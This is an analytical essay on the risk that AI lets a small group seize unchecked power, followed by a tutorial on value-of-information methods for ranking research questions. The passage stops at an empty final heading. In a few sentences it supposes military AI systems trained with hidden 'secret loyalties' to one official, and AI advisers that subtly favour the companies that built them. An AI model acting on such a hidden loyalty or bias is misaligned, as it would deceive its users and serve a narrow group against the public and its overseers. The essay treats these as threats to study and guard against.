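# Which Uncertainties Should Change Strategy on AI Power Concentration

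## The risk, the disputed choices and two kinds of crux

AI power concentration means a small group using AI to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be a company's leaders, a head of state with a few officials, or a mixture of the two. Wealth and power are unequal today, but many people still hold some. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Both figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

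Hadshar argues that anyone who wants to do something very large has to hire many people and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do the work, whoever controlled them would no longer need human workers' consent. AI systems might also build better AI systems, so that the first developer to automate its research pulls far ahead of the rest. Hadshar treats none of this as settled. The feedback loop may die out, capabilities may reach a ceiling, and competition and ordinary regulation may keep power spread out.

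The definition leaves out AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans, although Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve some of both. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a stricter test for the extreme case. A small group must acquire power through AI, use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrench the result so firmly that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only became very rich would fail this test, and so would a junta that fell within a year. Hadshar similarly says that seizing one government would be a step towards extreme concentration but might still fall far short of it, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

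### Three routes

A power grab is a deliberate seizure of control over a government or another powerful institution. Hadshar's main example is a military coup carried out with automated forces. Someone might train military AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, hack them, or give them a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Small forces have sometimes succeeded without AI. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In Hadshar's account, plotters win by keeping everyone else from coordinating against them. But mature democracies almost never have coups, so the worry that one could happen there depends heavily on the claim that AI would remove the need for human accomplices.

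Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a similar share might go to AI labour once AI does most jobs better than people. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would lose its financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Elections could continue, but in a scenario Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, voters back whichever candidate offers the best material benefits while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. This would be hard, because that country or company would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking.

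Epistemic interference is the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI systems can do, or persuasion campaigns tailored to individual legislators. Some might be unplanned, because events move too fast for most people to follow, or because AI advisers give advice that subtly favours the companies that built them. Hadshar considers this the least studied route and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration on its own. It would mainly weaken resistance to the other two.

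The routes reinforce one another. People who seize a government can enrich themselves and control information, and great wealth buys political influence, which makes a later power grab easier. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

### Who builds, who sells and who controls

People who argue about "concentrated" AI often mean different things. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) distinguished three meanings. Development is concentrated when a few companies or governments build most of the leading models. Provision is concentrated when a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated when a few people decide what the systems do. At one extreme, every major system obeys the US president, and at the other, billions of users each direct their own. Barnett saw clear signs of concentration in development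 and moderately strong signs in provision, but thought control was more diffuse because users choose the tasks.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts and found them almost evenly split on who will be able to develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in 2035. The survey found that 46% expected this ability to remain with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors.

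Barnett's scheme does not treat hardware separately, though concentration is easiest to measure there. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* traces what ChatGPT depends on: a model hosted on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026 and TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Dozens of model developers could therefore compete and still depend on the same few suppliers.

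A single policy can push these kinds of concentration in different directions. One example is publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Any company with servers can then sell access to the model, and competition among those sellers pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes. Provision spreads, though the number of companies able to train such a model may stay the same. Control spreads too, because developers lose it once they publish, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

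Tighter security inside AI companies slows the spread of capabilities to others, which concentrates development somewhat. It also makes it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in the company's AI systems or misuse them, which protects against a hidden concentration of control. Hadshar expects the second effect to outweigh the first, but she does not measure either.

In a comment on the copy of *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the three senses Barnett separates form a chain, because whoever builds or hosts the models can cut off everyone else's access, so others have control only as long as the builder or host allows it. Barnett replied that Amazon could in principle take back its cloud servers, but it depends on customers' money and so gives them wide discretion, and that contracts or law could protect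 users of AI in the same way. He conceded that a government able to nationalize AI might turn out to have held the real control all along.

The reply holds as long as hosts need customers. In the economic route, they might stop needing customers, because a developer with a large enough lead could earn more by using its AI workforce itself than by renting it out. Wide access today is therefore weak evidence about who would have control in a crisis, and the definition of AI power concentration is based on control.

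### Three disputed choices

Proposed remedies for the risk pull against each other, most plainly over three choices.

A government could merge all frontier AI development in its country or alliance into one project, or several developers could go on competing. People have called for a single project at both the national and the international level. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) makes a different demand, since a state can own several companies without merging them.

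Developers can publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify, or keep them closed and sell access. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging US policymakers not to impose broad restrictions on open weights (Miller 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

Governments can inspect and constrain AI companies more closely, or leave them largely to supervise themselves. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a voluntary White House review plan. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress who wants lawmakers to rein in the leading companies and pause advanced development.

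### Two kinds of crux

Each choice raises more open questions than anyone can investigate. A crux is an open question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. The term's use in AI debates comes largely from double crux, a method for working through disagreements. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method, and *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) explained it to the public.

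CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person favours them because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and would change their mind on learning that they don't. That belief is a crux for this person. If an opponent thinks uniforms have no such effect, and would change sides on learning that they do, the two have found a double crux, and they agree on what would settle their disagreement. Sabien cautions in the handbook version, *Double Crux*, that the method rests on informal theories and has not yet been formally studied.

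The method covers disagreements about how likely something is and about what to do. CFAR's instructions include a case where one person gives a claim a 60% probability and another gives it 90%, but CFAR also advises people to think "in terms of actions rather than beliefs" wherever possible. Most of the cases that Dan, a CFAR staff member, picked out as especially suitable are practical, such as whether to revive an old website or build a new one.

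The two sorts of disagreement can have different cruxes. Suppose a head teacher is worried about bullying and is considering uniforms, which cost parents money. She learns that bullying rises sharply in years with a large new intake, and that this year's intake is large. Her forecast gets much worse, but by the same amount with or without uniforms, so she has no new reason to choose either. Now suppose she learns whether uniforms stop pupils from picking on each other's clothes. If clothes account for only a small part of the bullying, the answer barely changes her forecast, but it settles her decision because reducing that part was her only reason for having uniforms.

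The size of the intake is a probability-relevant crux because the answer changes the estimated chance of the bad outcome. The effect of uniforms is a decision-relevant crux because the answer changes which option is best. A question can be both, and whether it is decision-relevant depends on the options. If the head teacher could also hire a counsellor, whose salary makes sense only in a bad year, the size of the intake would become decision-relevant too.

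This distinction comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and applying it to AI power concentration requires no theory specific to AI. Decision analysts measure the worth of an answer by how much they expect it to improve the choice. They call this the value of information and can calculate it exactly once they have quantified the options.

For AI power concentration, the equivalent of the head teacher's forecast is the headline probability, the overall estimated chance that extreme concentration happens. Expert surveys provide roughly this kind of figure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if present practices continue. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that for power centralization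 the chance stayed above 10% even assuming governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These fit power concentration poorly, because a small group could gain unchecked power without causing either.

Even a perfect estimate of the headline probability would not settle the three choices. Someone who raised their estimate from 10% to 30% would have a stronger reason to work on this problem instead of another one. But they still wouldn't know whether to merge the AI projects or keep them apart, because that depends on how the probability differs between the two options. Hadshar warns that closer government supervision could make a power grab by a company harder and one by officials easier, so whether oversight does more good than harm may depend on which effect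 is larger. A sign flip occurs when a different answer to a question like this changes a policy from doing more good than harm to doing more harm than good.

The first item on Hadshar's own list of things she wishes people understood better is a question about what to do. In December 2025 she remarked that people often work on interventions that help with only one route, which may be fine if the routes matter about equally. If one matters far more than the others, much of that work is aimed at the wrong route. For example, auditing AI models for secret loyalties would help against power grabs but do little about a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Evidence that shifted weight from power grabs to economic forces could therefore redirect most of the effort without changing the headline probability. Hadshar also raised the possibility of measures that help against every route,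 and named transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, as a good candidate.

Her second item is epistemic interference. She suspects it has an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every later contest too. But she found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice or how to stop it. If she is right about the timing, work on this route has to come first even if another route is more likely.

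The last item, which she finds less pressing, is what exactly makes extreme power concentration bad. Her own view rests mostly on common sense and on a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. A more specific argument is that a lone dictator might be idiosyncratic, or might never reflect on moral questions, and so waste most of what the future could offer. Anyone who accepts this argument should worry most about power grabs, because power rarely ends up with a single person in any other way. Hadshar adds that they would still have to decide whether to intervene late, when the attempt looks like a power grab, or early, when it looks like a gradual weakening of checks and balances.

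## How to calculate what an answer is worth to a choice

Decision analysts calculate the value of information by comparing someone who chooses today with someone who first learns the answer to an open question.

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed the mathematics for business decisions such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. *Value of Information*, a 2019 paper on research design, credits the two with first setting out the concepts in detail.

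### The inputs

Raiffa and Schlaifer begin with the options a decision-maker is comparing, the possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a payoff for each option in each state. If the decision-maker could gather evidence first, they add the available studies, with their costs and possible results. They leave the list of options to intuition, because someone must pick a few "reasonable contenders" before any formula applies. The calculation therefore omits any option that nobody thought of, along with any question that bears only on that option.

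The payoffs need a common unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director considering a new drug that may cure more patients than the old one but has unpleasant side effects. The director decides how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for the side effects, then subtracts that margin from the new drug's cure rate. For AI power concentration, a convenient unit is one percentage point of disaster risk, or a "point". A legislator who would accept 2 extra points of risk to avoid a policy's expense can count that expense as 2 points.

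All numbers in this example are invented. A legislator can leave frontier AI development to several projects (M) or merge it into a centralized project (C). The legislator cares only about the chance of disaster, here meaning extreme power concentration, and is uncertain about two questions.

Question A is whether one developer will gain a large lead over the others. The legislator puts the chance at 50%. M carries a 10% risk of disaster if no developer gains a large lead and a 30% risk if one does.

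Question B is whether binding checks on a centralized project are workable, for example whether inspectors could stop its managers from misusing it. The legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that they are. C is 5 points safer than M if the checks are workable and 4 points less safe if they aren't. These differences are the same with or without a large lead, since a merged project could also pull far ahead of its foreign rivals. The two questions are independent, so learning the answer to one wouldn't change the probabilities for the other.

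| State of the world | Probability | Risk under M | Risk under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large lead, checks workable | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| No large lead, checks unworkable | 35% | 10% | 14% |
| Large lead, checks workable | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Large lead, checks unworkable | 35% | 30% | 34% |

M's risk averages 20%. C has a 30% chance of being 5 percentage points safer than M and a 70% chance of being 4 points worse, so on average it is 1.3 points worse, at 21.3%. A legislator who has to vote today should choose M.

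### What perfect answers are worth

Write $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the probability of that state. In the example the payoff is the risk with a minus sign in front, so a higher payoff means a lower risk. Someone who chooses now works out the average payoff of each option and takes the best:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Someone who will learn the true state before choosing can take the best option in each state, and averages afterwards:

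$$V_{\text{all}} = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_a u(a,s)$$

The expected value of perfect information is $V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{now}}$. The two formulas contain the same numbers and differ only in whether the choice comes before or after the averaging. In the example, a fully informed legislator would choose C in the first and third rows of the table and M in the other two, for risks of 5%, 10%, 25% and 30%. Weighted by probability, these average 18.5%. Without that information the legislator faces a 20% risk, so perfect information is worth a reduction of 1.5 percentage points.

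*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Howard explains perfect information by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The largest fee worth paying is a ceiling on what any real study of the same quantity could be worth, so a decision-maker can reject a study that costs more without working out how accurate it would be. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* cautions that the ceiling covers only the uncertainty included in the model. The legislator's table has no row for AI takeover, so the 1.5 points don't limit the value of research into that.

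A research agenda needs a value for each question separately. Suppose question $Q$ has possible answers $q$. The value of answering it is:

$$V(Q) = \sum_q p(q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid q\right] - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid q]$ is the average payoff of option $a$ once the decision-maker knows that the answer is $q$. As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains, the formula takes two averages. The inner average is over everything the decision-maker still won't know after getting the answer, and the outer average is over the possible answers, because the answer isn't known yet. The result is called the expected value of partial perfect information.

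For question A, if the legislator learns that no developer will gain a large lead, the risk is 10% under M and 11.3% under C. If the legislator learns that one will, the risk is 30% under M and 31.3% under C. The answer moves the forecast up or down by 10 points, but M has the lower risk either way. The average risk stays at 20%, so the answer to A is worth 0.

Question B is whether the checks are workable. If they are, C carries a 15% risk of disaster and M a 20% risk, so the legislator switches to C. If they are not, C carries a 24% risk and M still carries 20%, so the legislator stays with M. The average risk is 30% of 15 plus 70% of 20, or 18.5%. Without the answer, the legislator would choose M at 20%, so the answer is worth 1.5 points, which is the whole value of perfect information. The answer doesn't change the forecast for M, so it reduces the risk only by leading the legislator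 to choose C when the checks are workable.

### Why an answer that can't change the choice is worth nothing

The result for question A holds for every question where one option, M, is at least as good as every alternative whatever the answer turns out to be. Each option's expected payoff today is the average of its payoffs under the possible answers, weighted by the chance of each answer. M is therefore also at least as good as every alternative today, so someone who chooses now can choose M. Someone who waits for the answer can also choose M, whatever they hear, so their expected payoff is the same and the answer is worth nothing to the choice.

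Learning the answer to a question has positive value if some answer with a real chance of coming back would make another option strictly better than the current choice. The decision-maker gains in that case and loses nothing in the others. A free answer can't have negative value, because the decision-maker can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. This last claim assumes that finding the answer doesn't change what other people do. Research on how a project's managers could evade inspectors might help the managers as well as the inspectors, and could then do more harm than good.

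Raiffa and Schlaifer's definitions give the same result. They define the worth of a particular answer as the gain from taking the best option given that answer, rather than the option the decision-maker would otherwise have taken. If the two options are the same, the gain is zero.

The calculation that A is worth zero assumes that the two questions are independent. Suppose instead that a large lead makes checks harder to enforce, so that checks have a 10% chance of being workable if a developer gains a large lead and a 50% chance if none does. The overall chance is still 30%, so M is still best today. But if the legislator learned that no developer will gain a large lead, C would be half a point safer than M on average, with a 50% chance of gaining 5 points and a 50% chance of losing 4, and the legislator would switch to C. This news has a 50% chance of arriving, so A is worth a quarter of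 a point, all of it because A is evidence about B. Before dismissing a question about timelines or the speed of AI progress, it is therefore worth checking whether it is evidence about something that does separate the options.

### The break-even probability

The legislator needs to know how likely workable checks would have to be before merging became the better choice. Call the probability $p$. C gains 5 points with probability $p$ and loses 4 points with probability $1-p$. The options are equal when

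$$5p = 4(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 44\%.$$

This is the break-even probability for B. The legislator should choose M if the probability of B is below it, and C if it is above. More generally, the break-even probability is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer derive a break-even value for any choice between two options whose payoffs change in a straight line with one unknown quantity, such as the fraction of defective parts in a batch. In these cases the choice depends only on the average estimate of the quantity, though the spread around that average still affects how much it would be worth to learn the quantity.

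The value of answering B is highest at the break-even point of 4/9, where it is about 2.2 points. Below 4/9 the value is $5p$, because an answer in C's favour saves 5 points. Above 4/9 it is $4(1-p)$, because an answer against C saves 4. If the legislator thought workable checks had a 5% chance, the answer would be worth 0.25 points, and at 90% it would be worth 0.4. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, the value of an answer depends on how uncertain people are about it, how strongly it affects the difference between the options, and how uncertain the decision is already.

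Suppose a second legislator puts the chance of workable checks at 60% and so wants to merge the projects, while the first puts it at 30% and wants to keep them apart. Learning the answer to B is worth 1.5 points to one and 1.6 to the other, and each would change sides if the answer went against them. This makes B what CFAR calls a double crux. The two can agree to pay for research on B even while they disagree about what to do in the meantime.

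One objection is that nobody can measure the 30%, let alone the 5 and the 4. Raiffa and Schlaifer regarded such numbers as the decision-maker's own weights and preferences, and thought that people who refuse to write them down still rely on them, only less consistently. They also defended the numbers as fairly objective, because responsible decision-makers usually have substantial evidence for them. That defense is plausible for defective parts, but much less so for a centralized AI project, which nobody has ever run. For such a project, the calculation can only make someone's guesses consistent with one another.

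But many choices need less precision than the formulas suggest. The legislator only has to judge whether the chance of workable checks is above or below 44%, and can then test how much that threshold depends on the other guesses. If the gain from workable checks could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points, the break-even probability ranges from 67% down to 33%. A legislator who believes the chance is 30% should choose M for now across that whole range, even though the value of answering B varies fourfold, from 0.6 to 2.4 points.

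### How likely, and with what effect

*Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) showed that analysts can badly overstate how much an uncertainty matters when they use a common test, the probability that a better estimate would overturn the decision. Overturning the decision often makes little difference to the result. Suppose another open question has a 45% chance of making C better than M, but only by 0.2 points. It would change the legislator's choice more often than B would, but its answer is worth only 0.09 points (45% of 0.2).

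The value of an answer is the chance that it changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does (Felli and Hazen, 1999, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*). For question B, this is 30% times 5 points, or 1.5 points, the same as before.

Felli and Hazen tried this on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave patients an expected 108 weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. The original analysts had varied their estimates and found the decision sensitive to five of them, above all to how much adding radiation to surgery improved disease-free survival. Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of the five exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, which is about nine days. The most valuable single estimate to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone,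 which the original analysts had not listed as sensitive. Learning all the estimates exactly would be worth about six weeks.

Felli and Hazen had to supply the probability distributions themselves, using ranges and remarks in the original paper, so the exact figures depend on how they read it. They left the decision-maker to judge how many weeks count as significant. According to *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), medical researchers have since adopted the measure, but engineers have mostly ignored it.

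### Imperfect evidence

Researchers might interview former weapons inspectors, or run exercises in which one team tries to evade another, to find out whether checks on a centralized project are workable. The results would be right only some of the time, so the legislator can't be certain of the answer from any study.

To value such a study, replace the possible answers in the formula for one question with the study's possible results, $z$:

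$$V(\text{study}) = \sum_z p(z)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid z\right] - V_{\text{now}}$$

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the expected cost of the study gives the net gain from commissioning it.

Suppose a study of B is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. In 1,000 cases like the legislator's, the checks are workable in 300, and the study gives a favourable result in 240 of those. The checks are unworkable in the other 700, and the study wrongly gives a favourable result in 140 of those. So 240 of the 380 favourable results are correct, and a favourable result raises the chance of workable checks from 30% to 63%. That is above the break-even probability, so the legislator merges the projects. An unfavourable result lowers the chance to about 10%, so the legislator keeps the projects apart.

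Acting on the favourable results saves 5 points in each of 240 cases and loses 4 points in each of 140. The net saving is 640 points over 1,000 cases, so the study is worth 0.64 points per case. Although the study is right four times out of five, it is worth less than half as much as a certain answer.

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. A favourable result would come up in 180 of the 300 workable cases and 280 of the 700 unworkable ones, so it would raise the probability of workable checks from 30% to only 39%. An unfavourable result would lower it to 22%. Both probabilities are below the break-even point of 44%, so the legislator would choose M after either result.

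| How often the study is right | Chance checks are workable after a favourable result | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.21 points |
| 80% | 63% | 0.64 points |
| 90% | 79% | 1.07 points |
| 100% | 100% | 1.50 points |

The value starts to rise from zero at an accuracy of about 65%. Less accurate research might shift expert opinion a little, but it wouldn't change this legislator's vote. Accuracy alone can also mislead. The legislator believes there is a 70% chance that checks are unworkable, so by that estimate someone who declared them unworkable without doing any research would be right 70% of the time. The declaration would still be worth nothing, because it would be the same whether or not checks were workable.

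Weak studies can be useful in combination. Suppose two studies are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both come back favourable in 108 of the 300 workable cases and in 112 of the 700 unworkable ones. When both are favourable, the chance of workable checks is 49%, just above the threshold, so the legislator would merge the projects. The pair is worth about 0.09 points, although each study on its own is worth 0. This small gain would disappear if both teams had interviewed the same misinformed inspectors.

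### Questions that are valuable only together

The same thing can happen with questions that have perfect answers. In a modified version of the example, the safety of a centralized project depends on two new questions. The first is whether the main threat would come from the project's managers or from the officials above them. The second is whether the available inspectors would be good at catching managers or officials. The questions are independent, and each is a 50:50 guess. C is 4 points safer than M if the answers match and 5 points less safe if they differ.

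C is half a point worse on average, so the legislator chooses M. Suppose the legislator learns only that the threat would come from managers. The inspectors are still as likely to be wrong for the job as right for it, so C is still half a point worse. Learning only what the inspectors are good at doesn't change the choice either, so each answer alone is worth 0. With both answers, the legislator finds half the time that the inspectors suit the threat, and then merges the projects and saves 4 points. The two answers together are therefore worth 2 points, more than B was worth in the original example.

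Howard's 1966 paper contains a milder case. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. The cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost in advance adds 1/96 to the expected profit, and learning the lowest rival bid adds 27/96. Learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two, 28/96.

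Someone who reviews open questions one at a time and discards any that couldn't change the choice alone may therefore discard two whose answers could change it together. This is a practical danger for research on AI power concentration, where one group might study who would abuse a centralized project while another studies what inspectors can detect. A long list has too many combinations to check them all. An easier precaution is to ask, for each question that looks worthless, whether the answer to another question would make it matter.

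### Whose choice it is

The worth of an answer depends on what the person who receives it can do. In Howard's bidding example, the lowest rival bid was only twice as uncertain as the company's own cost, but knowing the bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains the difference by what the company can control. If it knows the lowest rival bid, the company can bid just below that and win, or stay out if the price is too low. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid contracts that would lose money but can't tell whether it will win.

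Suppose the legislator has a third option, to keep several projects and also build a public reserve of computing capacity that the state could lend to a leading developer's rivals. In this example, the reserve costs the equivalent of 6 points of risk, and it cuts the risk by 10 points if a large lead appears and by nothing otherwise. The average reduction is 5 points, which is less than the cost, so M is still the best choice today. But if the legislator learns that a developer will gain a large lead, adding the reserve is 4 points better than M alone. Question A, which was worth nothing with two options, is now worth 2 points, more than B. Answering both questions is worth 2.9 points, less than the sum of their separate values, because in some cases each answer alone would lead the legislator to a different remedy, and only one can be adopted.

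Whether a question matters to a decision depends on values as well as options. Suppose another legislator shares all these beliefs but thinks losing competition between AI companies would be as bad as 6 extra points of risk. This legislator would consider merging the projects worse even if the checks work perfectly, since the checks save only 5 points. So B matters to the first legislator's decision but not to the second's, even though they agree on the facts.

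A company can't merge its rivals into one project, so the answer to B may be of no use to it. But it can decide whether to publish its models' weights and whether to let outside auditors look for secret loyalties. Whether auditors could find a secret loyalty is a crux for the decision about audits. If the company also cares about its profits, whether customers would pay more for an audited model is another.

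Funders mostly act through other people. Suppose a funder is considering paying for the study of B that is right 80% of the time, and only the first legislator could use the result. If there is a 25% chance that the legislator reads the study and acts on it, its expected benefit falls from 0.64 points to 0.16. The same money could instead train inspectors, which would lower the risk by 0.3 points for certain. The study is the better grant only if the chance of its being used is above about 47%. The crux for the funder is therefore whether the legislator will use the study, and it might be worth making a few phone calls to find out before paying for either grant.

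## Ranking questions by how far they move a forecast

The legislator's calculation requires a list of options and a payoff for each. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use forecasts, rank open questions without either. They rank a question higher the further its answer would move someone's estimate of a distant outcome.

### The conditional trees study

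In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) described the method and tried it on the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, meaning a world population below 5,000. They interviewed 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk, and three superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. After estimating the chance of extinction, each interviewee usually thought of events that could happen by an early date such as 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, then repeated the process for later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and has a probability on every branch.

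The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact criteria for yes and no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also scored popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the study's own were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

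The superforecasters' two highest-scoring questions reached 6.34% and 3.55% of the maximum score. The first is whether, by 2050, AI systems will cause more than a million deaths that nobody intended and the world will then fail to make a repeat noticeably less likely. The second, which is closer to power concentration, is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. It also has similar thresholds for internet access, housing and jobs. A separate group of 11 experts, who put the chance of extinction at 17% on average compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%, also ranked this question first among those due by 2030.

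These scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave the restrictions a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if they happened. That person's answers scored 25%, contributing about 3.1 of the 3.55 points in the average. The 6.34% score also depends on one strong opinion. None of the differences between individual questions on the shortlist was statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings.

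Even if the answer on the restrictions were a clear yes, the legislator would still need to know who ordered them. Orders from officials would be a reason not to give the state a centralized project, while orders from a company would be a reason to oversee companies more closely. The study's summary of the question doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after such an event, when a scare might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might expect this kind of event to provoke little useful response. In another of its projects, a similar group of experts said that escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage would lower their estimate, mostly because people would react. A forecaster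 has to predict that reaction, but the legislator helps decide it and so needs to know which reactions would work.

### What the score measures

Each forecaster supplies three numbers: the probability of the outcome $U$, the probability that the answer to the crux $c$ is yes, and the probability of $U$ if it is. The probability of $U$ if the answer is no follows by arithmetic. McCaslin and colleagues then use Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability $q$ is from an old one $p$:

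$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The divergence is zero if the probability hasn't changed, and it grows as the two numbers move apart. Its average over the two possible answers is:

$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

McCaslin and colleagues call this average the "value of information", although it measures improvement in a forecast and decision analysts use that term for improvement in a choice. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The average divergence is how much they can expect their score to rise from learning the answer.

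Someone who is already almost certain about $U$ can't gain much from any answer. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide by the most that each could gain, which is the gain from learning whether $U$ itself will happen. This maximum is the entropy of the forecast:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Dividing the expected reduction in entropy by the initial entropy gives the fraction that the answer removes on average, called the entropy score from here on. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses the undivided reduction, known in information theory as mutual information. It is calculated by comparing how often the crux and the outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated.

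No option, cost or payoff appears in any of these formulas.

### Questions A and B again

Question A was whether one developer will gain a large lead, and question B was whether binding checks on a centralized project are workable. The legislator forecasts a 20% risk of disaster with several projects, and this forecast has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Learning the answer to A changes the risk to either 10%, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, or 30%, with 0.881 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.675 bits, so the answer removes 0.047 bits on average, or 6.5% of the original entropy.

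That is slightly above the superforecasters' highest score for any question in the study. The more worried experts scored two questions higher. Whether the world will still lack a capable AI system that passes tests of alignment in 2070 scored 14.71%, and a question about heavy spending on AI with little attention to safety scored 10.19%. A's numbers are invented, but a question with that score would have ranked near the top of either group's list.

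The answer to B leaves the risk under several projects at 20%, so its entropy score is zero.

| Question | Entropy score, risk under several projects | Entropy score, risk under a centralized project | Worth to the legislator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a large lead | 6.5% | 5.9% | 0 |
| B: workable checks | 0% | 1.0% | 1.5 points |

Scoring the questions on the risk under a centralized project barely helps. B then scores 1.0%, because its answer moves that risk from 21.3% to either 15% or 24%, but A still scores almost six times as much. Building the legislator's response into the forecast isn't enough either. When a forecaster knows that the legislator will merge the projects if the checks are workable and otherwise keep them apart, B's answer moves the risk to either 15% or 20%, and B scores about 0.4%.

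The rankings differ because the entropy score measures changes in one probability at a time, while the choice depends on the difference between two probabilities. That difference can stay the same when the forecast changes a lot, or change sign when the forecast changes only a little.

### Narrowing a disagreement

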